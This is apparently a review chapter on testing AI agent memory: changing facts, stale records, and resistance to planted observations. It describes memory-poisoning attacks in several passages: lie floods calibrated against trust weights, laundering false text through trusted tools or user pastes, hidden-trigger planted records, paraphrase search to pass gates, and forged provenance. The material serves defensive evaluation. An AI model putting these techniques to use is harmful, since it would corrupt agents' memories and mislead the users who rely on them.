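*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* reports that the defence holds against any number of lies while channel trust is at most 0.5, and fails above about 0.55. The gap between the two figures probably reflects the number of lies in the largest flood tested. If the four trusted reports each have a trust of 0.9, fifty lies outweigh them once the channel's trust exceeds about 0.54, and five hundred lies do so at barely more than 0.50. The 0.5 limit also applies only when there are two candidate values.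 With n candidates, a report supports the value it names once its trust exceeds 1/n. If there are six possible cities, about seventy lies at a trust of 0.2 would outweigh four reports at 0.9. An attacker can also create extra candidates by naming them, because Nous adds each new value to its list.

A simpler way round the defence, which the preprint acknowledges, is to get the lie into data that a trusted tool reads and passes on. If the text takes on the tool's trust level, attack success returns to 100%. It falls back to 0% when the text keeps the trust level of its original source, a technique called *taint tracking*. The author only characterises this remedy and has not built it for a working system.

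The cap also suppresses true information that comes through a low-trust channel, as when the delivery service confirms a real change of address. When a reliable source corrected the record through a channel with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. It fell to 21% where other reports were noisy, but only to 88% where conflicts were rare. The formula treats an honest correction below the break-even point the same as a lie, so the 0% and the 54% come from the same setting and should be reported together.

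The author repeated these tests in a small coding assistant with a language model and a single repository. When a false report of a move to MongoDB came through the web channel, it misled a memory that stores everything, but not Nous. The same report misled Nous when it came through a trusted tool. Nous also rejected a true correction that the simpler memory handled correctly. The effects therefore also appear when a language model reads the memory, though the author still assigned the trust levels by hand.

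### Choosing what to keep in too little space

A memory with limited storage can lose a fact because something less useful took its place. *WritePolicyBench* (El Cham, 2026) simulates this with streams of 200 snapshots of eight software interfaces. In the default regime, about 8% of the snapshots contain a change worth keeping. Other regimes group the changes into short bursts, fill the stream with near-duplicates, or both. At each step, a policy can write the snapshot, merge its differences into an existing record, delete an older record, or do nothing. It must stay within a budget that ranges from 1,024 bytes to about a million.

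The benchmark uses no questions and instead scores the snapshots left at the end against those that mattered, using the F-measure. It also computes *regret*, the value of the best selection that would have fitted the budget minus the value of what the policy kept. Finding the best selection requires an oracle that knows every snapshot's value in advance. This oracle can only store whole snapshots, so a policy that merges differences can beat it, and El Cham records the resulting negative regret as zero. The oracle's score is therefore not an upper limit, and a policy with zero regret may not be optimal.

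With 10,240 bytes in the default regime, keeping the most recent snapshots scored 0.122, merging scored 0.513, and writing only snapshots with a priority above 0.5 scored a perfect 1.000. The simulator supplies this priority as a hint correlated with the hidden value, so the perfect score mostly measures the quality of the hint. El Cham rightly defines a separate track for policies without the priority, but the paper's main tables come from the track that includes it.

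More surprisingly, a policy that deletes its lowest-priority record only when space runs out fell from 0.505 to 0.155 as the budget grew from 10,240 to 102,400 bytes. The larger budget had room for the whole stream, so the policy kept every record, and perfect recall scores only 0.155 when about 8% of the records matter. Testing a gate only with ample storage, or only with a tight budget, could therefore miss how it behaves in the other case. The streams contain no lies, though, so accepting an observation can at worst waste space.

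### From a scripted reversal to real files

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) takes a simulation one step closer to a real environment. Its memory system stores each observation as a key, such as the type of task, and a value, such as the tool that worked. It then counts later observations that support or contradict the record. When contradictions dominate, the system revokes the record and moves it to an archive outside normal retrieval.

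Each simulated run has 160 tasks in four phases. In the third phase, a hidden rule reverses which tool succeeds, while the tasks look much the same. Over 50 runs, TEPA succeeded on 95.0% of the tasks in that phase. Outdated memory was worse than no memory, since agents that kept every record or used last-write-wins succeeded on 21.0%, while an agent with no memory succeeded on 30.9%.

The second version replaced the symbolic tasks with generated data files and real tool libraries. The accepted tool changed for one file type and stayed fixed for the other, as a control. The system without memory scored 29.8%, the two weaker memories scored 20.3%, and TEPA scored 95.0%, as it had in the first version. Zhou and colleagues attribute this match to the schedule of changes and the deterministic update rule that both versions share. TEPA's failures, about two in forty tasks, come just after the reversal,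 before enough contradictions have accumulated. The second version rules out a fault in the symbolic scoring, but it tests the memory rule in nearly the same way as the first.

Last-write-wins failed on a clean reversal, which it should handle easily, because in these tests it recorded only successful experiences. The old record stayed until the agent found the new tool by chance. On a set of single-fact questions from MemoryAgentBench, an external benchmark that states each new fact explicitly, last-write-wins and TEPA tied at 89.0%, while keeping everything scored 58.3%. TEPA's 74-point advantage therefore applies to changes that an agent must infer from its own failures. The diagnostic upper bound, a memory reset exactly when each phase began, scored 81.2%, below TEPA, because it used a weak method for choosing tools.

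Revocation also stopped helping when questions required a chain of facts (4.0%, against 8.0% for keeping everything) or a very long history (0%, against 35.0%). The tests did not include an attacker. TEPA can revoke a record once at least three outcomes are available and the recent success rate is below 34%, so anyone able to fake a few failures could remove a true record.

### What the simulator supplies for free

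Several of these scores depend on information, most clearly the labels, that a deployed memory would have to find for itself. Nous reached 100 with reliabilities that matched the truth, and the threshold policy reached 1.000 with a hint about hidden value. An experimenter can test this dependence by corrupting the label in a growing share of cases, including some where it points the wrong way, and plotting the score. Removing the label entirely is a cruder but still useful test. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of a gate that filters observations before storage, identifies verification status as the input most open to criticism as oracle information. Without it, the gate still scored 98.0% using source reputation and novelty. The gate therefore depends little on verification status, although a deployed system would still have to obtain source reputation.

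Provenance needs its own test, because a correct channel label can still mislead. The laundering test for Nous is one example, and *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026), a study of changing and planted preferences, includes another. In *CAPTURE*, an attacker plants a claim in a document, and the user later pastes the passage into the conversation, so it carries the user's label. Against a filter that accepts updates only from the user's channel, ordinary injections through documents and tools succeeded 4.8% of the time, while pasted ones succeeded 43.6% of the time. A simulation can reproduce this attack by adding one step that passes false text through an honest channel before it reaches the gate.

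Scripts also give the update rule a finished triple of person, attribute and value, whereas a real system has to extract these from prose. On 30 facts about a real repository, Nous could answer everything with perfect extraction and 97% when a language model did the extraction. The author regards the 3% loss as a minimum, because the test displayed every stored belief and a real retriever would miss a misfiled one. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted the keys instead, TEPA's success after the reversal fell from 95.0% to 88.6% with 10% of the keys wrong and to 77.7% with 20% wrong. That is the right sort of check, but extraction errors probably cluster on awkward phrasings, which an attacker can choose.

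A scripted attacker sends the same lies whatever the defence does. The remedy is to give the attacker the defence's rule and let it search for attacks that pass. Hossain and colleagues gave their attacker the released weights of their trained gate and had it try 32 paraphrases of each attack, keeping the one most likely to pass. Attack success rose from 11.5% to 24.7% against the trained gate, but only from 20.0% to 22.1% against the provenance filter. The trained gate lost its lead, and the remaining difference is too small to settle which defence is safer. Attacks written by twelve outsiders succeeded 18.3% of the time. The search is even easier in a simulator, where a program can try thousands of arrival schedules and channels, including bursts like the one that defeated the three-of-five gate.

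A subtler assumption is that observations don't depend on the system's earlier answers. But agents often store their own work and copy from it later. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its mistakes. The paper calls this *experience-following*. An agent that queried medical records got 13.04% of its tasks right when it stored everything it produced, compared with 16.89% when it used a fixed set of 100 examples. The figures for a driving agent were 32.48% and 40.53%. Storing everything made almost no difference for a third agent, which classified network attacks.

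These agents generated their own false observations without any attacker, so the share of bad input depended on how well they had answered before. Accuracy rose to 38.86% for medical records and 50.94% for driving when answers were stored based on a comparison with the correct answer, in effect an oracle gate. With a language model as the gate, accuracy improved for medical records (31.35%), but the driving agent reached only 37.03%, lower than with its fixed memory. To isolate the effect of feeding answers back into memory, Xiong and colleagues ran the driving agent again with the same retrieved examples but with correct outputs in place of its own. When the agent stored everything, the gap between the runs widened over time. A simulator can include this loop by feeding some answers back as new observations and using the same kind of error-free run as a control.

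The remaining danger is tuning a rule on the same simulator that will score it. Zhou and colleagues varied TEPA's thresholds and found that most changes made little difference, but this shows only that the settings are robust on the kind of stream they used. A better test is to freeze the parameters and change the generator, the drift rate and the adversarial share. Hossain and colleagues kept users, topics and attack texts separate between training and testing, and reserved one family of text-generating models for the test. They then tried the frozen system on a benchmark built by others, where a plain recency-based memory slightly outscored it on revising beliefs (0.79 against 0.78). They also tested it on the recorded histories of 40 people, where its lead over the strongest untrained rule shrank from 5.4 points to 4.5. The researchers had written the attacks in those histories themselves,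 so only the tracking of preferences passed an outside test.

### Where simulation is the better instrument

Most of these faults make the rule look better than it is, so failures in a simulation are more informative than successes. If a defence fails with exact labels and perfect extraction, it is unlikely to work in a full system unless the language model adds a check that the simulation lacked. The laundering result is one such failure. It took a few lines of code to produce, and it shows that channel labels alone cannot protect a memory whose trusted tools read untrusted text.

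Simulations also provide some quantities that can't be measured elsewhere. In *When to Forget*, Simsek (2026) tested a simple score that rates each stored memory by the success rate of the tasks for which the system retrieved it. Checking this score requires knowing how useful each memory really is, which nobody knows for a deployed agent. Simsek gave each of 100 simulated memories a true usefulness between 0 and 1, retrieved eight at random for each task, and set the chance of success to their average usefulness plus noise. After 10,000 tasks, the rank correlation between the score and true usefulness was 0.89, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

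Simsek calls this the best case and then tests less favourable conditions. When harder tasks drew on different memories, good memories were marked down for failures they hadn't caused, and the correlation fell to about −0.33. The ranking was now partly reversed, and in a live system it would have looked no different from a sound one. Restricting the score to hard tasks raised the correlation only to 0.14. A last experiment used real text and a standard retriever for 3,000 tasks. Outdated memories fell to a score of 0.17 and specialised useful ones settled at 0.77, but some memories also gained credit because the retriever kept returning them alongside useful ones. The simulation had predicted that fault, and had suggested that about 30% variety in what the system retrieves together would be enough to correct it.

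## Experiments with changing facts and no attacker

Experiments with changing facts and no attacker test whether a system with a real language model can notice a change stated somewhere in a long conversation, store it, find it again and use it. Most simulations skip these steps by giving the update rule the value directly. In the language model experiments, every statement is true when it enters the conversation, so a wrong answer can't be the result of a lie.

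### A timeline with dates

The experimenter first lists each value of a fact and the dates between which it was true, then writes the text that the system will read. In the next example, the user from the earlier one moves again and announces the move in advance.

| True from | True until | City | What the user typed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 9 June | Busan | "I live in Busan" (5 January) |
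| 10 June | 31 October | Seoul | "I moved to Seoul" (10 June) |
| 1 November | no end date | Incheon | "I'm moving to Incheon on 1 November" (20 September) |

On 1 October the experimenter asks one question about the present and one about the past.

| Answer | "Where do I live?" | "Where did I live in March?" |
|---|---|---|
| Busan | stale | correct |
| Seoul | correct | premature |
| Incheon | premature | premature |
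| "I don't know" | abstaining | abstaining |
| Daegu | other error | other error |

A value is labeled correct if it was true on the date the question is about, stale if it was no longer true, and premature if it was not yet true. If the user later moves back to Busan, "Busan" is correct again, and a system that never updated will give the same answer as one that followed every move. Only a question about the time the user lived elsewhere can distinguish the two systems.

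Three papers test memory on changing facts without having a language model decide what is true. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) uses 892 real facts from Wikidata, a public database that dates many of its entries by year. Each fact, such as an athlete's team or a politician's office, had a single value in any year from 2010 to 2020 and changed at least once. Templates turned the values into sentences, which the memory received in date order. The other two papers generate their facts. *MEME* (Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of which facts depend on which and computes the later answers from the graph's rules. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes each scenario as a short program of updates, exceptions and retractions, and replays the program to get the answer.

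A model may already know real facts from its training. Murshed checked for this by asking the questions without memory, and the two answering models got 8.8% and 24.4% right. Jung and colleagues avoid the problem with invented values, such as a medicine called Thrynexol. A model can't recall a made-up user's home city from training, but it could still guess it correctly, since a model guessing a Korean city will probably say Seoul.

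The timeline also needs facts that never change, because a memory that deletes old records too readily can correctly update where the user lives after every move and still lose where they were born. Murshed found this problem in a reimplementation of ERASE, a published method in which a model reviews the five stored facts nearest to each new statement. The smaller of two reviewing models deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement did not mention. For 13.3% of the facts in that test, the returned records contained no version, old or new.

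A test's wording can also reveal the answer. If the old sentence carries a label such as "deprecated", a system can pick the new one without using any information about time. Yadav (2026) found in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* that removing such a label from an earlier test lowered the baselines' accuracy by up to 14 points. The old and new sentences in Yadav's tests therefore differ only in the value.

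### What to measure around a change

Suppose the experimenter asks about each fact repeatedly, before and after it changes. Five measures cover most of what matters:

accuracy before = correct answers before the change / questions before the change

accuracy after = correct answers among the first w questions after the change / w

steps to recovery = the smallest k for which answers k + 1 to k + m after the change are all correct

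stale-fact error rate = answers that give a replaced value / questions about changed facts

accuracy on unchanged facts = correct answers about them / questions about them

Requiring m correct answers in a row, say three, stops a single lucky guess from counting as recovery. Some systems never recover, which leaves k undefined, so the experimenter should report the share of changes followed by recovery alongside the median k.

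A single average over the stream hides most of this. The three-of-five gate of the worked example scored 98.0% at h = 0.01 with no attacker, but its accuracy in the first two steps after a change was zero. In a more extreme example, there are twenty facts with fifty questions each, and two of the facts change halfway through. A system that never updates gets 50 of the 1,000 answers wrong and scores 95%. A system that updates at once but makes a random slip in 6% of its answers scores 94%. After the change, the first system gets every question about the changed facts wrong, while the second gets 94% of them right.

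Letting a model decline to answer can also hide its reliance on outdated facts. In one of Yadav's tests, on changed configuration settings, ordinary retrieval gave the old value in 5% of answers when the model could decline and in 35% when it had to answer. Stale-fact error rates are hard to compare between papers unless they state whether the model could decline.

Jung and colleagues guard against a different false success. A system that never stored the user's hobby will correctly leave it out of its answers after the user asks to have it deleted. They therefore give credit on questions about deleted and dependent facts only if the system answered correctly both before and after the change.

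### Kinds of change

The kinds of change in this table can combine, because some describe how a change reaches the system and others describe how it unfolds over time. For example, a silent change can be sudden or gradual.

| Kind | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | "I moved to Seoul" | Replacing a value when the text names the new one |
| Implied | The user asks how to connect the electricity in a new flat in Seoul | Inferring a change that nobody announced |
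| Cascading | The user moves, so the stored commute no longer applies | Revising facts that depend on the changed one |
| Silent | A button on a website starts to do something else | Noticing a change from results alone |
| Sudden | One value ends and another begins on the same day | Speed of recovery |
| Gradual | The user cooks at home a little more each month | Telling a trend from exceptions |
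| Reversed | The user moves back to Busan | Accepting an old value as current again |

### Stated changes, and the old record beside the new one

Even when a change is stated explicitly, a retriever that ranks records by similarity to the question can return the outdated record, because the old and new sentences are nearly identical. On the 468 facts that Murshed kept for testing, the top record was outdated for 53.0% of questions and current for 46.4%. Putting the more recent of the two best matches first raised the share of questions with a current top record to 92.5%.

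That gain did not carry over to the answers. The answering model read the top five records, and reordering them still left it with both the old version and the new one. With no dates shown, the accuracy of the model qwen2.5:14b fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, while that of glm-4.6 rose from 61.1% to 67.7%. When Murshed gave qwen2.5:14b the same records in reverse order, the 23-point loss became a 14-point gain.

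To isolate the effect of the leftover records, Murshed compared two memories that returned the same top record for all 468 questions. One kept every version of a fact and the other overwrote the old version. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Memory | qwen2.5:14b, no dates | glm-4.6, no dates | qwen2.5:14b, years shown | glm-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every version | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
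| Overwrites the old version | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

These memories would score the same on a benchmark that checked only the top record. Murshed proposes measuring *contamination*, the share of questions for which the retrieved records include both a current and an outdated version. The memories differ on this measure, at 99.8% versus 0%. The last two columns matter just as much in practice, because printing the year next to each record nearly closed the gap without deleting anything.

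Yadav makes the strong claim that similarity can't show whether a new statement contradicts a stored fact or repeats it. In Yadav's labelled pairs, sentences that contradicted a stored fact had a slightly higher average similarity to it (0.81) than sentences that repeated it in other words (0.80), since changing "port 8000" to "port 8080" is a smaller edit than a paraphrase. MemStrata, the memory system made by Yadav's company, instead splits each statement into a subject, a relation and a value. If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, the system marks the old record as ended and stops retrieving it.

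On four sets of changes to software projects, MemStrata answered 95–100% of the questions correctly, against 20–43% for plain retrieval. When both systems were forced to answer, plain retrieval gave the old value 15–40% of the time and MemStrata 0–3%. Yadav says that retrieval, by construction, cannot avoid this error. That is true when retrieval shows the model no dates, but in Murshed's experiment just showing the year raised plain retrieval from 55.8% to 95.9%, so a fair baseline should include the dates. The sets are also small, with 20 to 30 scenarios each, and even zero errors in 20 trials is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 14%.

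Yadav also tested MemStrata on fixed facts about a project, where it scored 82%, close to plain retrieval's 86%. An earlier version that merged similar records to save space scored 62%, although it had a perfect score on two of the four sets of changing facts.

In both studies, it is easy to tell when two statements concern the same fact. When Murshed replaced full names with short forms after the first mention ("Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard"), the score on the top record for a memory that matched names exactly fell from 97.2% to 16.9%, because the memory could no longer identify which record to overwrite. Approximate name matching scored 71.4%, or 83.1% when the system also applied it to the question. Facts with several values at once, such as the languages someone speaks, cause the opposite problem, because a rule that keeps one value per relation will delete true ones.

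A memory system can record a change correctly and still not use it. In Murshed's test, Graphiti, an open-source memory that stores validity periods, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search ignored the marks. The top record it returned was current for 34.7% of questions, and for 83.3% once Murshed put the valid records first.

### Implied and cascading changes

People seldom announce that something they said earlier is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark implies, without stating it, that an earlier one is out of date. In half of them, both remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another. For example, if a user who cycles to work breaks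 a leg, the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

Each scenario has three questions. A direct question asks, for example, whether the user still cycles to work. A misleading question assumes the old state still holds ("Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"). A planning question, such as a request to plan this week's commute, mentions neither remark. The table gives the percentage of answers that a judging model accepted.

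| System | Same attribute: direct / misleading / planning | Cascading: direct / misleading / planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the conversation | 30.0 / 0.0 / 11.0 | 9.5 / 0.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reading the conversation | 92.0 / 30.0 / 71.0 | 69.0 / 14.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini | 91.0 / 78.0 / 32.0 | 89.0 / 75.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest ordinary model in the test, but it still accepted most of the false premises. When a new session arrives, CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, looks for stored facts that the session might affect, even indirectly, and marks each one as valid, outdated or unresolved. This helps a great deal with direct and misleading questions. However, CUPMem does worse than Gemini at planning, which is probably closest to everyday use, and the overall column doesn't show this.

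Chao and colleagues also looked inside LightMem, which scored 17.8% overall, the best of the existing memory systems they tried. It often retrieved the new evidence without having determined which record was current. For the misleading questions, it retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 99.0% of those answers were still wrong. When new evidence came in, the matching old record was among the top three that LightMem retrieved in 60.5% of cases, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old records as needing an update.

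Some of the cascading scenarios require a bold inference. In one, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors, and the system is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. The user may have moved, but might also be on holiday. A memory system that drops a stated home address on evidence like this will score well here but also be easy to mislead.

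*MEME* removes the guesswork by stating the dependency in the conversation, for example that a change of health condition to high blood pressure means switching the medication to Thrynexol. Let v be the dependent fact, p* the new value of the fact it depends on, and φ the stated rule. The right answer is then

v* = φ(p*) if the conversation gave a rule, and "uncertain" if it did not

The same formula applies at each step in a chain of dependencies. Abstaining is correct when no rule exists, which is one reason to label abstentions separately instead of counting them all as errors.

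Across 100 conversations and 694 questions, six memory systems averaged 62% on recalling a fixed fact exactly, 17% on no longer reporting a deleted fact, 3% on a dependent fact with a rule, and 1% on a dependent fact without one. Memory was not the only bottleneck, since gpt-4.1-mini, the model behind all six systems, also scored 3% on dependent facts with a rule when it read the entire conversation. The questions are answerable, though. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 91% over all the tasks when Jung and colleagues gave it just the relevant facts. A system in which Opus maintained a simple file of notes partly closed the gap, at about seventy times the baseline cost. Opus worked out the new dependent value when the change arrived and wrote it down, so the retriever could find it later.

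Fan and colleagues also state the dependencies, in 234 scenarios with 322 questions. Alongside the true program, they ran several shortcut rules, such as "trust the most frequent value" or "repeat the stated total without recomputing it". A scenario is useful when a shortcut gives a different answer from the true program's full replay, because the scorer can then label a system's answer as current, as the mistake the shortcut produces, or as some other error. They also included cases where the old answer is still right, to catch systems that discard it unnecessarily. Their own system, StateMem, stores facts with links between those that depend on each other, and flags the dependents whenever a fact changes. It answered 36.3% of questions correctly with one model, against 20.5% for the best alternative, and 23.3% with a smaller model, against 14.9% for the best existing memory system. These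 are clear gains, but StateMem still left most questions unanswered or answered them wrongly.

### Silent changes

With a silent change there is no new statement to store. *GLOVE* treats a memory as outdated when the same action in the same situation now has a different distribution of outcomes:

Q_then(outcome | situation, action) ≠ Q_now(outcome | situation, action)

The difference may be visible, as when a click opens another page, or appear only in the reward, as with the "warm color" shop. The system compares each result with the stored results of the same action. After several unexpected results in a row, it repeats the action multiple times, deletes the contradicted records and stores what it has just seen. If it can't repeat the action, it hides the old records and waits for the situation to come up again. *GLOVE* reports that this often brought performance back from near-failure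 to high success rates in web navigation, planning and control tasks.

Checking the world directly is more reliable than weighing one sentence against another, but it can take many trials. By the paper's bound, estimating the probabilities of an action's two possible outcomes to within a total error of 0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 220 repetitions, although one is enough if the environment is deterministic. Many personal facts, such as the user's move to Seoul, can't be checked this way because the agent can't repeat the event.

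Gradual change is harder for this design because one ordinary result resets the count of surprises. Suppose the system needs three surprises in a row to react, and the new outcome stays rare enough in its stored history to count as a surprise. If the new outcome now occurs every time, the system reacts after three encounters. If it occurs half the time, the expected wait is 14 encounters, and at 30% it is about 51. StaleBench, STALE and Yadav's sets would not reveal this delay, because their facts all jump from one value to another.

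In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, without telling the agent. Their agent stores rules of the form "if condition C holds and I do A, then Y follows". A rule can influence its actions only after support from enough separate episodes, objects and tests. After a counterexample, the agent first narrows the rule to the conditions where its evidence still holds. It suspends the rule if too little evidence remains, and retires it only after repeated counterexamples leave no support. The agent revised its outdated rules and recovered after the switches, as TEPA did in its scripted reversal. A suspended rule keeps its evidence, which should help when a change is reversed. However, this method delays replacement rules, which must pass the same thresholds before they can guide the agent.

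### Data that change behind the system

Many deployed assistants answer from copies of company databases, so their operators must decide how often to refresh the copies. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulates a company's software licences, users, prices and contracts, and records every change in a permanent ledger, so the right answer for any moment can be looked up. A wrong answer counts as a *freshness error* if it was right when the system last refreshed the data it used, and as a reasoning error if it was already wrong then.

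Older caches did not produce more stale answers, as the researchers had expected they would. On 180 questions, the system made 7, 4 and 4 freshness errors at cache ages of 1, 14 and 28 days. It refreshed fast-changing data every day and slower data every 7 or 30 days, so the age of the original copy hardly mattered. With refreshing switched off, errors rose from 4 to 45 at 28 days but did not change at one day.

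The drift rate h explains this. If a refresh counts as an observation, h is the chance that a fact changes between two consecutive refreshes. A question asked at a random moment comes, on average, halfway through that interval, so for small h about h/2 of the cached copies are out of date. The cache's age does not affect this fraction. Experimenters should therefore vary the refresh interval relative to the rate of change, as Singh and colleagues recommend, rather than just wait longer.

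Their two-way split can mislabel errors in answers that combine several facts. The scorer checks the answer against the facts as they stood at the oldest refresh involved. If the system read one fact on Monday and another on Thursday, the combination may never have been true on any single day, and the scorer then counts a timing error as a reasoning error.

### When the answering model knows better

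MemoryAgentBench includes a task called FactConsolidation, in which numbered statements contradict each other and the one with the higher number counts as current. Many of the later statements are false in reality. For example, the memory may receive the true statement that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and later the false statement that Thomas Kyd wrote it. "Thomas Kyd" is then scored as the correct answer.

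The score mixes two behaviours. Roughly,

score = P(current statement reaches the answering model) × P(model follows it)

A score of 45% could mean that the memory finds the statement 45% of the time, or that it always finds the statement but the answering model uses it only 45% of the time. In *CMI-Mem*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give an example of the second problem. The memory held the invented fact that Theodor Herzl spoke French, but their answering model could recognise that this was false and answer "German" from its training. They dropped the version of the task that needs several reasoning steps, arguing that it penalises models with more world knowledge. They also replaced the benchmark's text-match scoring, which gives credit to an answer that names both the old and the new value.

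In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the failure occurs after retrieval. Qwen2.5-7B answered 45 of 100 questions correctly from a short list of retrieved statements, although the list always included the current statement. They then built two lists of four statements for each of the 74 questions that had an older, conflicting statement. One list held the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the other replaced an unrelated statement with the outdated one. With the outdated statement included, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, and the larger Qwen3-14B's fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the outdated value.

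The perfect scores on the first list show that both models would repeat an invented fact if nothing else they were shown contradicted it, under a prompt that told them to do so even against ordinary knowledge. The experiment can't show why the outdated statement won on the second list, since it was usually also the true one. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using unfamiliar names, or swapping the order so that the real fact comes last. If the errors then vanish, the model was relying on its training, and the statement's age had little to do with them. Murshed's models did well once they were given the years, on real facts that they mostly couldn't recall from training. That result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

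### How well a credulous system does

In the worked example, last-write-wins scored 100% whenever ε was zero, at every drift rate. Tests with stated changes and no attacker come close to that condition. Murshed tried a rule that keeps every statement containing the subject's name and returns the most recent. Its top record was current for 99.6% of the questions, compared with 97.9% for an oracle given the exact grouping of statements. Murshed notes that the main test is built so that the newest value is the current one. MemStrata's rule of retiring the old value depends on this too. If it receives "The user has relocated to Daegu" in a form it can parse, it will retire Seoul, as it retired Busan, whether or not the statement is true.

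Some of the designs do test whether a system updates its memory too readily. A system that records the newest city without its date fails when a user announces a future move, and one that invalidates too much fails Fan and colleagues' cases in which the old answer is still valid. The misleading questions in *STALE* are the closest to an attack, because the newest text contains a false premise. But the premise is false in every one of those questions, so a system can score full marks by rejecting any premise that conflicts with its memory. That system would also reject a true statement from a user whose leg has healed and who mentions, while asking about tyres, that they ride to work every day.

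## Experiments with planted observations and fixed facts

Experiments on resistance to attack keep the facts fixed and add observations that are false or carry an attacker's instructions. For example, if the user lives in Busan throughout and the experimenter plants a sentence placing them in Daegu, an answer that names Daegu is an error, and the experimenter knows which sentence could have caused it.

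### Planting at a controlled rate

The experimenter writes a harmless history, such as fifty observations about a user, and decides how many hostile ones it should contain. Making each observation hostile with probability ε gives the intended share only on average. With fifty observations and ε = 0.1, the number of hostile ones averages five with a standard deviation of 2.1, so one run may contain two and another eight. Fixing the number at five and randomising only the positions removes this variation.

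Results also depend on whether the planted text replaces an honest observation or is added to it. If it replaces one, accuracy can fall simply because the memory never received a true statement. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by appending the attacker's text to the genuine result of a tool call, so the agent still receives everything it would have received without the attack.

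Each attacked run also needs a matching run without the attack. In *MemPoison*, the clean run fills the memory with harmless background records before the model answers a question. The poisoned run uses the same records and question, but also passes the planted text through the same memory system before the model answers. An answer counts as corrupted only if it matches the attacker's target, so ordinary mistakes don't inflate the attack success rate.

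### Three places to measure a share

An attack accounts for a share ε of the arriving observations, a share of the stored records, and a share of the records that the retriever returns.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 records, one of them planted, and the system retrieves eight records for each question. When a question is one the planted record was built to match, that record takes one of the eight places. It then makes up 12.5% of the records given to the answering model, which is 125 times its 0.1% share of the store. A retriever that picked records at random would return it for only 0.8% of questions. If only one question in fifty matches the planted record, its average share of retrieved records over all questions is 0.25%. An experimenter should therefore say whether a retrieved share covers all questions or only the targeted ones.

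The step from arrival to storage can also concentrate an attack. Let a be the fraction of hostile observations that the memory manager stores, and b the fraction of honest ones. Then

stored share = εa / (εa + (1 − ε)b)

Most conversation contains nothing worth keeping, so b, the fraction of honest observations the manager stores, may be small. If 1% of observations are hostile (ε = 1%) and the manager stores all of them but only one in ten honest observations, planted records make up 9.2% of what it adds. A gate can reduce this share by lowering a, the fraction of hostile observations stored, but the share rises if the gate lowers b by a larger factor.

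Gowda (2026) tested three published attacks in *MEMSAD*, using a store of 1,000 synthetic records from which the retriever returned five. The first attack planted five records, and the retriever returned at least one of them for every targeted question. The second planted ten and succeeded on 14% of the questions, while the third planted fifteen and succeeded on 7%. The first attack did best despite planting the fewest records because its records matched the questions most closely.

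The first attack, however, relies on a hidden trigger in the question, so the attacker also needs a way to get the trigger into what the user asks. When the test questions lacked the trigger, the attack reached only 25% of them. The two figures describe attackers with different access.

### Count, repetition and persistence

Five planted records among 100 and 50 among 1,000 are both a 5% share, but only the 50 can fill all eight places in the retrieved set. An experimenter can separate the effects of share and count by comparing 5 in 100 with 5 in 1,000, which changes only the share, and with 50 in 1,000, which changes only the count. The simulated flood against Nous changed both at once because it added more and more lies to four true reports.

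Repetition is the number of times the same claim arrives. One system may store twenty copies as twenty records, while another may store them as a single record with a higher probability. Persistence is how long a planted record stays in the store. One record that stays for a year can affect more answers than twenty that the system deletes the next day.

Even a weak attack can eventually affect a user if its records persist, because each new question may retrieve one. If 14% of questions retrieve a planted record and the questions are independent, the chance that at least one has done so passes 90% at the sixteenth question. Gowda puts this point at four sessions. But independence is a strong assumption. If the store doesn't change, the same question retrieves the same records, so a user who keeps asking one question is affected either always or never.

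Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, varied the count directly. Their system, CURATOR, manages memory for agents on small devices with little storage. It ranks each record by

(value − λ × harm) / size in bytes

and evicts the lowest-ranked records when space runs out. The harm estimate includes a provenance term, which is higher for records that came from outside, that resemble instructions, and that the agent's own later experience has not reinforced. The researchers planted between two and fifteen records and measured success on a set of questions the attacker had targeted. Without the provenance term, attack success was near 80% across the whole range. With the term, it was zero throughout.

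Two planted records did about as much damage as fifteen, which suggests that the number mattered little once a few were in place. The sweep started too high to show where the attack begins to fail. The proportion of planted records in memory also seems to have mattered little. With four planted records, the attack success rate was 75% both for a memory that kept everything (287 KB) and for one that discarded the oldest records (107 KB), although planted records made up a much larger part of the smaller memory.

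Wu and colleagues explain that the attack success rate was zero because the gate scored every planted record below its admission threshold. The result therefore shows only that these attacks had the features the gate screens for. When the attacker could forge a record's origin, success rose to 30% with fifteen records. Removing the provenance term changed ordinary task accuracy only from 60.5% to 60.4%, so a test without attacks would have shown almost no benefit from the term.

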